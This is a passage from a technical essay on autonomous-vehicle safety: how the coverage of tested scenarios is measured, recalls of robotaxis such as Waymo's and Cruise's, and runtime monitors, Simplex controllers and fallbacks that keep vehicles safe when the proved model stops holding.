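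The developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which sort of city they are in. In the first city, almost no kind of surprise will have occurred exactly once in 100 million miles, so the estimate will be close to zero. In the second, nearly all the surprises will be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. The developers will then know that finding and fixing surprises is not working, but the estimate will not help them find the other 49,900. They also cannot avoid the problem by agreeing on a sufficient number of tests in advance because, as Li and colleagues note, for any number of tests, some distribution has a tail heavy enough to keep the unseen share near 100 per cent.

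Henry Liu and Shuo Feng described a related problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving data that it is hard to train a system to handle them or to measure how well it does so.

Accelerated simulation is the main technical reply. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in a million. A simulator can make this happen in one encounter in ten, and count each resulting crash as 1/100,000 of a crash to correct for the increased frequency. Testers then see as many dangerous cut-ins in a thousand simulated encounters as they would in 100 million real ones. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that simulated drivers trained to create danger at critical moments made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

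This is a good reply for rare events that developers have listed and whose frequency they know. Like Li and colleagues' method, the correction uses this ratio and fails when the event is missing from the tests. If the simulator contains no lorries with polished doors, running it 100,000 times faster will not produce one. In Koopman's heavy-tailed case, most of the danger comes from such missing events.

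The other reply is to set an upper limit on the total risk from everything unseen, without identifying any of it. A mile driven safely is evidence about every hazard that could have occurred in that mile, including ones nobody has named, so a heavy tail does not invalidate a crash rate measured on real roads. But Kalra and Paddock calculated that establishing a low limit takes an enormous amount of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing that amount and found substantial shortcomings in all of them, and nothing that could fully replace driving on real roads.

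### An attribute nobody thought of

Suppose the taxi's developers have tested all 256 boxes in a grid, so their coverage is 100 per cent. An engineer then notices that none of the tests included tram tracks. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for them doubles the grid to 512 boxes and reduces coverage to 50 per cent, although the taxi is as safe as it was before. A missing attribute does not lower the score until somebody thinks of it, so developers who think of fewer attributes can report higher coverage.

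Automated measurement has the same problem. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which of 95 kinds of conflict, taken from a large study of human drivers, occur in a driving recording. The program can show that a company's recordings contain no head-on approaches, but it has no label for a conflict outside the 95. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes the same limit in programs that group similar scenarios. The groups cover the possible scenarios only if the features chosen for the comparison are complete.

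In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) searched about 250,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle, and labelled any scene that matched none of them "unknown". This catches some situations missing from the list, but their description of a scene covers lanes, crossings and road users and leaves out weather, so an icy straight road is treated like any other straight road.

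Engineers are more likely to notice a missing attribute if they repeat tests that belong in the same box. If the taxi passes one day and fails the next, the cause may be something that the grid leaves out, such as the angle of the sun. This works on a test track or a street, where the sun is present whether or not anyone listed it, but a simulator contains only what its programmers put in.

Another practice is to have people who did not develop the software write the list. Hawkins and Alexander expect them to make different mistakes from the developers, because describing the world is a different task from writing a driving program. That is plausible, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

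Type II coverage can also help by revealing a recorded vehicle or moment that fits no category, but this depends on what the recordings contain. The highD data distinguishes only cars and trucks, so it could not show that a catalogue has no category for motorcycles.

### Verifying coverage in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants for certification of a machine-learning component to show that their tests cover its whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to do this. Engineers start from a defined ODD, merge similar attributes, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide each attribute into intervals, called bins. The tests must put the system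 into every remaining combination of bins at least once, and a program lists the combinations still missing.

The researchers, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS X. They used five variables: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advisory. With the chosen bins, these give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then assumed that the intruder was flying level and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 combinations.

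They reduced this number further by using the physics of the encounter. The ownship can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or 53 feet a second, and a near collision requires a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the aircraft can therefore be in danger only if the gap is at most

100 + 53τ feet

With ten seconds left, any gap above about 630 feet is safe. The researchers also removed encounters in which the ownship was already moving away vertically from the intruder, which left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 per cent. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that even a large dataset may cover few of the possible situations.

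The physical rule is better than removing combinations because they look unlikely, since anyone can check it, but it is reliable only if the intruder is in level flight. In one of the ACAS X counterexamples, the ownship was descending below an intruder that was descending faster. Under Stefani and colleagues' rules, that ownship counts as moving away, so the encounter needs no test. Their claim to keep every safety-relevant combination therefore holds only for intruders in level flight. For manoeuvring intruders, they suggest widening the altitude limit to allow for both aircraft's vertical speeds, but the rule about moving away would also have to change.

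The method does not tell engineers whether the ODD they started from has the right attributes. This is less serious for a component like VerticalCAS than for a camera, because the system's advice depends only on the five variables. If engineers kept all five, they could in principle cover its inputs completely. They would still not have covered every encounter in which the advice could be wrong. None of the five variables describes a third aircraft, so the tests could reach 100 per cent coverage without checking whether an advisory to climb sends the ownship towards one.

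## What has happened when driverless cars met situations they could not handle?

Most of the situations that driverless cars have handled badly on public roads would appear on any competent developer's list. They include stopped school buses, flooded roads and lanes closed for repairs. A car can fail in a situation that its developers listed, so it helps to sort the failures into four groups:

- The developers' model did not include the situation.
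- The model included it, but the software did not recognise it.
- The software recognised it but gave priority to something else.
- The developers had restricted the car to avoid it, but the restriction did not work.

Companies don't publish their full lists of situations, so this sorting relies mostly on what they have told regulators. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars.

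### Before 2025

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles an hour, and with *b* = 6 it could have stopped in 32 metres. But the safety driver was looking at her phone, and Uber had not designed the software to handle people crossing the road away from a crossing. The software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not calculate her path. When it finally predicted a collision, it waited a second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

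In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

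In Phoenix that December, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo (2024) describes the pickup as angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane the whole time. Because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions, the software mispredicted the pickup's path. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too soon.

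Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars moved off while waiting for school buses. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A new software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A waiting car could then calculate that it was blocking the school bus and move off to clear the road.

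The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and carried on. Police issued 12 citations between then and mid-November. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had sent a correction to all 3,067 cars. It reported no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

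The instruction to make way for buses had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous when Waymo changed a different component. Miles driven before September were therefore no evidence that the updated cars would wait for school buses. Butler and Finelli described this difficulty when they treated each corrected program as a new one.

The correction may not have worked either. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both can be true, because the later violations may have happened before March, or without a police officer there to see them. NHTSA has not yet established what caused them, so the cause could be the same conflict of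 priorities or a new fault.

### A city without traffic lights

The next failure came in December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco (Machine Herald, 2026). Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the street.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

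Waymo's model therefore included dark traffic lights, and each car handled them roughly as intended. But the developers apparently had not modelled hundreds of cars needing the same staff in the same few minutes. Suppose forty staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 80 a minute. They can easily serve a few cars at one broken light, but if 800 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. A grid of situations for a single car doesn't cover this, because the number of other cars asking for help isn't a property of the junction.

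### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

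Waymo did not yet have a software fix, so it narrowed the ODD. The same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), records that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The April restriction does not seem to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. These may have been slower streets, which the restriction didn't cover. If so, Waymo had based the restriction on the type of road in the first incident rather than on the flooding. Otherwise, the weather controls failed to predict where the floods would be. Pausing service across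 whole cities avoids the danger in both cases.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had trouble with roadworks there at least three times in the following year, and each time Waymo imposed a restriction.

The first cluster of incidents was in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a slip road and into roadworks. These closures had been planned, so a map could have included them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries to the software not recognising the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

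On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered the roadworks. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo that drove through roadworks in San Francisco that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

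Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and later recalled 3,871 of them. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down if it might already be in them. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the recall documents, eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. On 6 November, in San Francisco, a car briefly used the hard shoulder as it tried to pass police vehicles that were driving slowly across the lanes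 to hold back traffic. The police manoeuvre, called a traffic break, is a normal way to clear a stretch of road in California.

On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in California, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its cars, and at the end of the month it was still working on a remedy. The DMV will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

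The restrictions differed in what the car had to detect. The April and June restrictions let the cars use freeways as long as they could recognise a closure, so they relied on the ability that had just failed. The May and November bans barred the cars from freeways altogether, which routing software can enforce without recognising traffic cones. Waymo's ODD in California consists of a written statement and a map, which Waymo says the DMV approved in November 2025. Such a map may not show a lane that workers close for one night.

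This makes it hard to say whether a car was inside its ODD, a question NHTSA asks Waymo in one of its investigations. A car in a closed lane, a few metres from road workers, may still be on an approved road, in approved weather and at an approved speed.

### Directions from a police officer

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, after a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled to it to do so. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

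This is probably the Austin crash from that month in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The report gives a speed of 8 miles an hour and lists no reported injuries. Waymo finished correcting the software on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The car recognised the officer and followed the instruction, so its developers had clearly thought about police directing traffic. The software failed because it did not keep the instruction once the officer was out of sight. In 2018, Uber's software also lost information it had detected and still needed, because it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

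Waymo's cars have caused trouble at other emergencies without hitting anything. During a grass fire beside a Californian freeway in August 2025, police told drivers to go back the way they had come, but a Waymo car could not. Machine Herald, citing TechCrunch, reports that a remote worker called 911 and that an officer spent about half an hour moving the car. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, until a police officer got in and drove it away.

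### How many were truly unforeseen?

The table sorts twelve of these cases and gives a judgement on whether a proof about the planner, the software that chooses what the car does, would have exposed each fault.

| Case | Group | Would a proof about the planner have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with a bicycle, Tempe, 2018 | Not in the model | Only the delay in braking |
| Pedestrian under the car, San Francisco, 2023 | Not recognised | No |
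| Pickup towed backwards, Phoenix, 2023 | Not in the model | No |
| Police turning traffic back on a freeway, 2025 | Apparently not in the model | No |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrongly prioritised | Yes |
| Power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | Not in the model on that scale | No |
| Closed slip roads, Phoenix, April 2026 | Not recognised | No |
| Flooded fast road, April 2026 | Wrongly prioritised | Yes |
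| Flooded streets, May 2026 | Restriction not effective | No |
| Police officer hidden by traffic, May 2026 | Not recognised once hidden | Yes, if the model allows for it |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area, May 2026 | Not recognised, wrongly prioritised or both | Possibly |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Restriction not effective | Unclear |

Only three of the twelve situations would surprise an experienced driver: the pickup, the woman under the car and the police turning traffic round on a freeway. A situation that was "not in the model" may still have been foreseeable. Uber's engineers must have known that people cross roads away from crossings every day, but they left this out of the software.

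Recalls are a biased sample, however. Companies and regulators usually act when the same failure happens repeatedly, and repeated failures tend to involve common situations. A surprise that occurs only once is less likely to lead to a recall, so these cases can't show whether Koopman is right that most of the remaining danger comes from a heavy tail of rare events. They show that a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles can still have trouble with common situations. Adding more situations to the list would have done little to prevent the failures involving school buses and closed lanes, because Waymo already knew about both.

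### What a proof would have caught

The school-bus fault is the best case for formal verification. A car that has stopped for a school bus must stay where it is until the bus has turned off its lights and retracted its stop arm. A model checker could search the decision software for a way to break this rule while letting the prediction software report anything. The search would find a violation when the prediction software reported that the car was in the way of the bus. Selvaraj and colleagues similarly allowed any request from the planner when they checked the lane-change software at Zenuity.

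It would probably have found one before the September release as well. Tests of the older software could have passed because its predictions didn't trigger the fault, but a model checker can find a fault without the component producing the wrong output. Writing the two rules down would also have shown that they conflict, because no software can always make way for a bus and always stay still beside it. Somebody would then have had to decide which rule comes first.

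Temporal logic is well suited to expressing the fault at the junction in Austin. The rule is that after an officer tells the car to stop, it must stay stopped until an officer tells it to go. A model checker misses the fault if the model assumes the officer is always visible. If the model allows passing traffic to hide the officer, the search quickly produces a trace in which the officer signals, a vehicle blocks the view, and the car moves. The rule also needs a way to end, because the officer might leave without waving the car on.

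The flood is less straightforward. A proof would easily have shown that the software could drive into water it had classed as possibly too deep. But a car that stopped for every doubtful puddle on a 40-mile-an-hour road would risk being hit from behind. Engineers have to decide how sure the software must be that the water is too deep before it stops the car, and they need measurements of water to do this because a proof cannot set that threshold.

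This assumes that the planner is ordinary code that a tool can search, or at least that such code can overrule a learned planner. Waymo has not published enough to show whether either is true. The proof would also have to cover the component that failed. In Phoenix, the planner may have acted reasonably on a report that the slip road was open. Given such a report, software of the kind Fisher and colleagues wanted to verify, which never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, would also have driven into the roadworks.

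### A good average and repeated failures

None of these cases contradicts the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The best independent comparison is still the one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own, more recent figures amount to about 180 injury crashes over 271 million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. Rivers reports that Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

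An alarming failure can have almost no effect on such an average. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet drove about 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Over that distance, it would have had about 15 injury crashes at its usual rate, and human drivers would have had about 82. The eleven incidents in closed lanes caused no injuries, so they do not add to Waymo's total. Even if one in five had injured somebody, the total would have risen only to about 17, still about 80 per cent fewer than for human drivers.

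The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that driving into roadworks is safe. If each incident had a one in five chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance (0.8¹¹) of no injuries in eleven incidents. An injury rate leaves out other harms, such as the delay to the ambulance in Austin.

Waymo's failures also come in clusters. Five cars drove into roadworks on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. The cars share their software, so a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* treats every mile as independent, which is roughly true of human drivers, since one person's mistake seldom makes the next person more likely to repeat it. A fleet with shared software could have an excellent record for years and then have several serious crashes at the same place in one night. One update can correct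 every car, but Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes after two rounds of changes.

The average covers people who face very different risks. A passenger crossing San Francisco on ordinary streets is probably safer in a Waymo than with a typical human driver. Someone resurfacing a freeway at night gains little from that, because their risk depends on how often cars drive through the cones. The DMV based its ban on the presence of those workers and did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets.

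## What can the software do when the world leaves the model?

A proof applies to the car only while the proof's assumptions hold, and a test catalogue covers only the situations it lists. Engineers still have to decide what the software should do when the road is more slippery than assumed in the proof, or when the taxi meets something nobody listed. Usually, a simple program called a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions or the safety property still hold, and a fallback takes over if they don't.

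### A simple controller in reserve

The oldest of these designs is the Simplex architecture, which engineers introduced so that they could upgrade control software safely while a system was running. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts:

- an advanced controller, which does the job well but is too complex to prove safe
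- a baseline controller, which is simple enough to prove
- switching logic, which decides which of the two is in charge

The baseline controller can keep the system safe only from certain states, which make up the recoverable region. When the advanced controller proposes an action, the switching logic computes every state the system could pass through before the next decision if it carried out that action. If any of these states lies outside the recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

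For the car approaching an obstacle, the baseline controller applies full braking, and *R* is the set of states in which *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*, the invariant from the braking proof. With the numbers from that proof, the advanced controller may accelerate if the obstacle is at least 36.0 metres away, and may hold the car's speed constant if it is at least 35.3 metres away. At shorter distances, the baseline controller brakes.

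The logic has to switch to the baseline controller while the car is still inside *R*. Once the car has left *R*, no controller can stop it in time. If the logic switched only when the safety property failed, the collision would already have happened.

Switching to the baseline controller too early is also a problem. Reachability tools over-approximate the reachable states, so the region they can prove safe is often smaller than the region that is actually safe, and the baseline controller takes over when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by doing some of the proving during operation. When the advanced controller proposes an action that leads outside the known region, a tool tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from there. If it succeeds, the new states are added to the region and the advanced controller stays in control.

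The test used a simulated racing car at two Formula One circuits, Spielberg and Silverstone. The baseline controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. The first region took about 20 minutes to compute, and each extension took less than a second. The car needed many new proofs on its first lap and about 40 per lap later on. However, the model lets the car change speed instantly, so stopping always works. A real car needs distance to stop, and the region would have to allow for that.

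The same weakness affects Simplex in general. It protects the car from mistakes by the advanced controller, but the engineers calculate *R* from a model. If the brakes deliver 3 instead of 6, a car 36 metres from the obstacle is already outside the true region, but the switching logic will still let it accelerate. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the system deviates from its model, and that estimate can also trigger the switch. The design handles some physical failures as well as software ones.

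### Comparing the motion with the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive a check of this kind from the verified model itself. The braking theorem used square brackets to mean "after every possible run". Their method uses angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run". Write *d* and *v* for one sensor reading and *d*⁺ and *v*⁺ for the next. The formula

⟨control ; motion⟩ (*d* = *d*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺)

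is true if the model has some run that leads from the first reading to the second. In that case, the theorem covers what the car has just done. Otherwise the car has moved in a way that the model doesn't allow, and the proof no longer applies.

Evaluating this formula on the road would mean solving differential equations between one decision and the next. The theorem prover KeYmaera X does the hard work in advance by turning it into plain arithmetic, and proves that the arithmetic implies the original formula. For a moving car under full braking, with *t* seconds between readings, the condition is

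0 ≤ *t* ≤ *e*, *v*⁺ = *v* − *bt* ≥ 0, *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt* + *bt*²/2

Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second. With *b* = 6, its speed a tenth of a second later should be 19.4. On the wet road the sensors measure 19.7, so the brakes are delivering a deceleration of (20 − 19.7)/0.1 = 3. The condition fails and the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor needs some tolerance because no sensor is exact. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, a braking value calculated over a tenth of a second may be wrong by 2 metres per second squared. A measured value of 4.5 could then come from brakes delivering either 3 or 6. Over two tenths of a second the error falls to 1, and the monitor can distinguish the two cases.

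For this car, that is far too late. Weak brakes don't show up in the measurements until the car uses them, and by then it is 34 metres from the obstacle and needs 68 to stop. The fallback can't help because it uses the same brakes. Gentle braking earlier in the trip would have revealed nothing, because a road that allows a deceleration of 3 also allows 1 or 2. But if the car had braked hard at the previous junction and measured a deceleration of 3, the software could have put that value into its rule, without a new proof, and kept 70 metres clear.

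This check, which Mitsch and Platzer call the model monitor, can react too late, so they add two others. A controller monitor compares each decision with the proved rules before the car carries it out, and substitutes a safe action if necessary. A prediction monitor checks whether the decision would keep the car within the invariant until the next cycle even if its motion departed from the model by a limited amount. For example, if the real acceleration may exceed the chosen one by 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 35.7 metres instead of 35.3 to hold its speed. This allowance covers a slight downhill slope during one cycle, but not brakes working at half strength all the way to a stop. Mitsch and Platzer state that no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far reality may differ from the model.

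In *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to imperfect sensors. They show that the monitor detects a departure from the model at the earliest possible moment, and that the system could still recover, according to the model, if the fallback took over immediately. On a wet road, that recovery could fail if the model assumes stronger braking than the road allows.

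These monitors do the same job as the switching logic in Simplex, but *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that they come with a proof of their own correctness and check the motion as well as the controller. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the guarantee to the running program, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining check during operation is whether the physical surroundings behave as the model assumes.

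### Blocking only the unsafe actions

When a monitor rejects an action, the simplest response is to brake. A shield interferes less because it removes the actions that would break the invariant and lets the controller choose among the rest.

Suppose a neural network controls the car at 20 metres per second, 35.5 metres from the obstacle. It gives accelerating a score of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1. Accelerating requires 36.0 metres, so a monitor with a braking fallback and a shield would both reject it. The monitor would then brake, while the shield would hold the speed, which has the next-highest score and requires only 35.3 metres. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the network learns from the actions it will be allowed to take.

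Prebet and colleagues tried both designs on the first of their highway networks, and each alone prevented its crashes behind a braking car. With the shield, the gentler method, the network held its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps. It never did so with the braking fallback, but its average score in the simulator was the same.

The shield Prebet and colleagues used is meant to block actions only while the other cars behave as the model says, because outside the model there is no proof that the permitted actions are safe. The simulator's behaviour differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers therefore kept only the most important part of the check on the surroundings, which was whether the cars' positions and speeds satisfied the invariant. They also had to loosen the invariant's speed limits to suit the simulator. The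 version that prevented the crashes therefore ignored most departures from the model. That was reasonable in a simulator, where the researchers could count the crashes afterwards, but on a road somebody would have to decide in advance which departures are harmless.

### Leaving the ODD, and meeting something new

Engineers can also monitor the ODD directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for an automated parking system. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes to conditions that a car can measure. They then divide each condition into numerical bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst band of fog covers visibility below 60 metres.

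Crossing one of these limits doesn't have to stop the car. A Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities, combines the measurements with evidence about the training data, the tests and the detector's own uncertainty. It produces a confidence score that changes with the conditions. Experts supply the first probabilities, and engineers can refine them with data. The work is a proof of concept, and one of the limits it produced shows why people need to review such refinements. A program that learned the limits from simulations put the car outside its ODD when the car's headlights were brighter than about 60 lux at some sun angles. It's hard to see why brighter headlights should make pedestrians harder to detect, so the rule may reflect the simulator more than the detector.

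An ODD monitor can raise an alarm only about attributes that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. A novelty detector is meant to detect conditions that nobody listed in advance. It measures how much the current sensor data, such as a camera image, differs from the software's training data, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

Unfamiliarity isn't the same as danger, though. A van painted as a giant strawberry would look very unfamiliar but be no harder to avoid than any other van. The lorry with polished doors might look just like an empty road, so the detector could miss it when the taxi most needs a warning.

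False alarms also add up. Suppose the detector checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one image in a million. A car would have one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 1,440 a day. If the fleet met something new and dangerous four times a day, and the detector caught it every time, only about one alarm in 360 would be genuine. If each alarm stopped a car, the fleet would block streets all day. If each alarm went to remote staff, the staff would soon learn to dismiss them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real dangers.

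### Where to stop

Whatever triggers the alarm, the vehicle needs a safe state to move into, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. This is usually a stop in a suitable place. Stopping in the wrong place can obstruct traffic, as Waymo cars did when they blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

On a freeway, stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than carrying on. A driver approaching from behind at 65 miles an hour, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 114 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the driver will hit it or have to swerve. Reaching the hard shoulder is better, but from the far lane it might take three lane changes. If each takes five seconds, the car travels more than 400 metres and has to detect the traffic beside it throughout. If the alarm came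 from a failing camera, the fallback needs another sensor.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a ship in open water but a poor one in a narrow channel. A ship can usually stop without being hit from behind, but not quickly. If a 200-metre ship needs fifteen of its own lengths to stop, it will travel 3 kilometres. Once stopped, it can barely steer, and wind and current may push it ashore.

An aeroplane can't stop, so it has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. Its fallback must navigate, avoid other aircraft and handle the weather, possibly for a long time. If the nearest runway is 20 minutes away and the software makes ten decisions a second, the fallback has to make 12,000 correct decisions, compared with the 33 the braking car makes before it stops. A small drone has an easier option, since it can land where it is if nothing is underneath.

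The choice of fallback also changes the Simplex design. If the baseline controller only has to stop the car in its lane, it can recover from nearly any state with enough road ahead. If it has to bring the car to the hard shoulder, *R* shrinks to the states from which that is possible, and the switch must happen much earlier. On a bridge with no hard shoulder, *R* may be empty, so the planner has to check that the car is fit to cross before it reaches the bridge.

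### A vehicle in a warehouse

Two studies from the University of York combine lists of situations with formal verification. The first, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), concerns a robot vehicle that patrols a warehouse whose rooms are joined by automatic doors. The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from fixed objects, people and other robots, and slow down in doorways.

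The grid has four yes-or-no attributes: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether there is an obstacle in its path, whether a person is present, and whether another robot is. That gives 16 situations. To this grid, Proma and colleagues add the probability of moving from each situation to another, or to a failure, as estimated from tests. When the vehicle has nothing around it, for example, the next step has these probabilities:

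| Next situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.85 |
| The vehicle goes through a door | 0.06 |
| Another robot appears | 0.05 |
| A person appears | 0.03 |
| Failure | 0.01 |

The grid is now a Markov chain, so a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of failure from any starting situation. The chance of failure in fewer than ten steps is 20 per cent when the vehicle starts with nothing around it. It is highest, at 44 per cent, when only another robot is present, and lowest, at 11 per cent, when an obstacle, a person and another robot are all present. Engineers can use this ranking to decide which situation to fix first, or to keep the vehicle out of the worst one.

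Surprisingly, the most crowded of these situations comes out safest. This might be because the vehicle slows down in a crowd, or because the estimates are poor. An engineer should find out why before relying on the ranking. The failure rates are also much too high for a real warehouse, so the study is best read as a demonstration of the method.

The calculation leaves out the four of the 16 situations that combine a door and an obstacle. The method drops any situation the tests don't produce, and the researchers assume for this example that the tests never produced those four. They acknowledge that the method can therefore miss rare but dangerous situations. Yet their own hazard analysis had singled out doorways as critical, and an obstacle in a doorway is what one would most want to test. Readers can't see the gap in the ranking, which covers only the other 12 situations, though the original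 grid of 16 would have shown it.

### A ship outside its ODD

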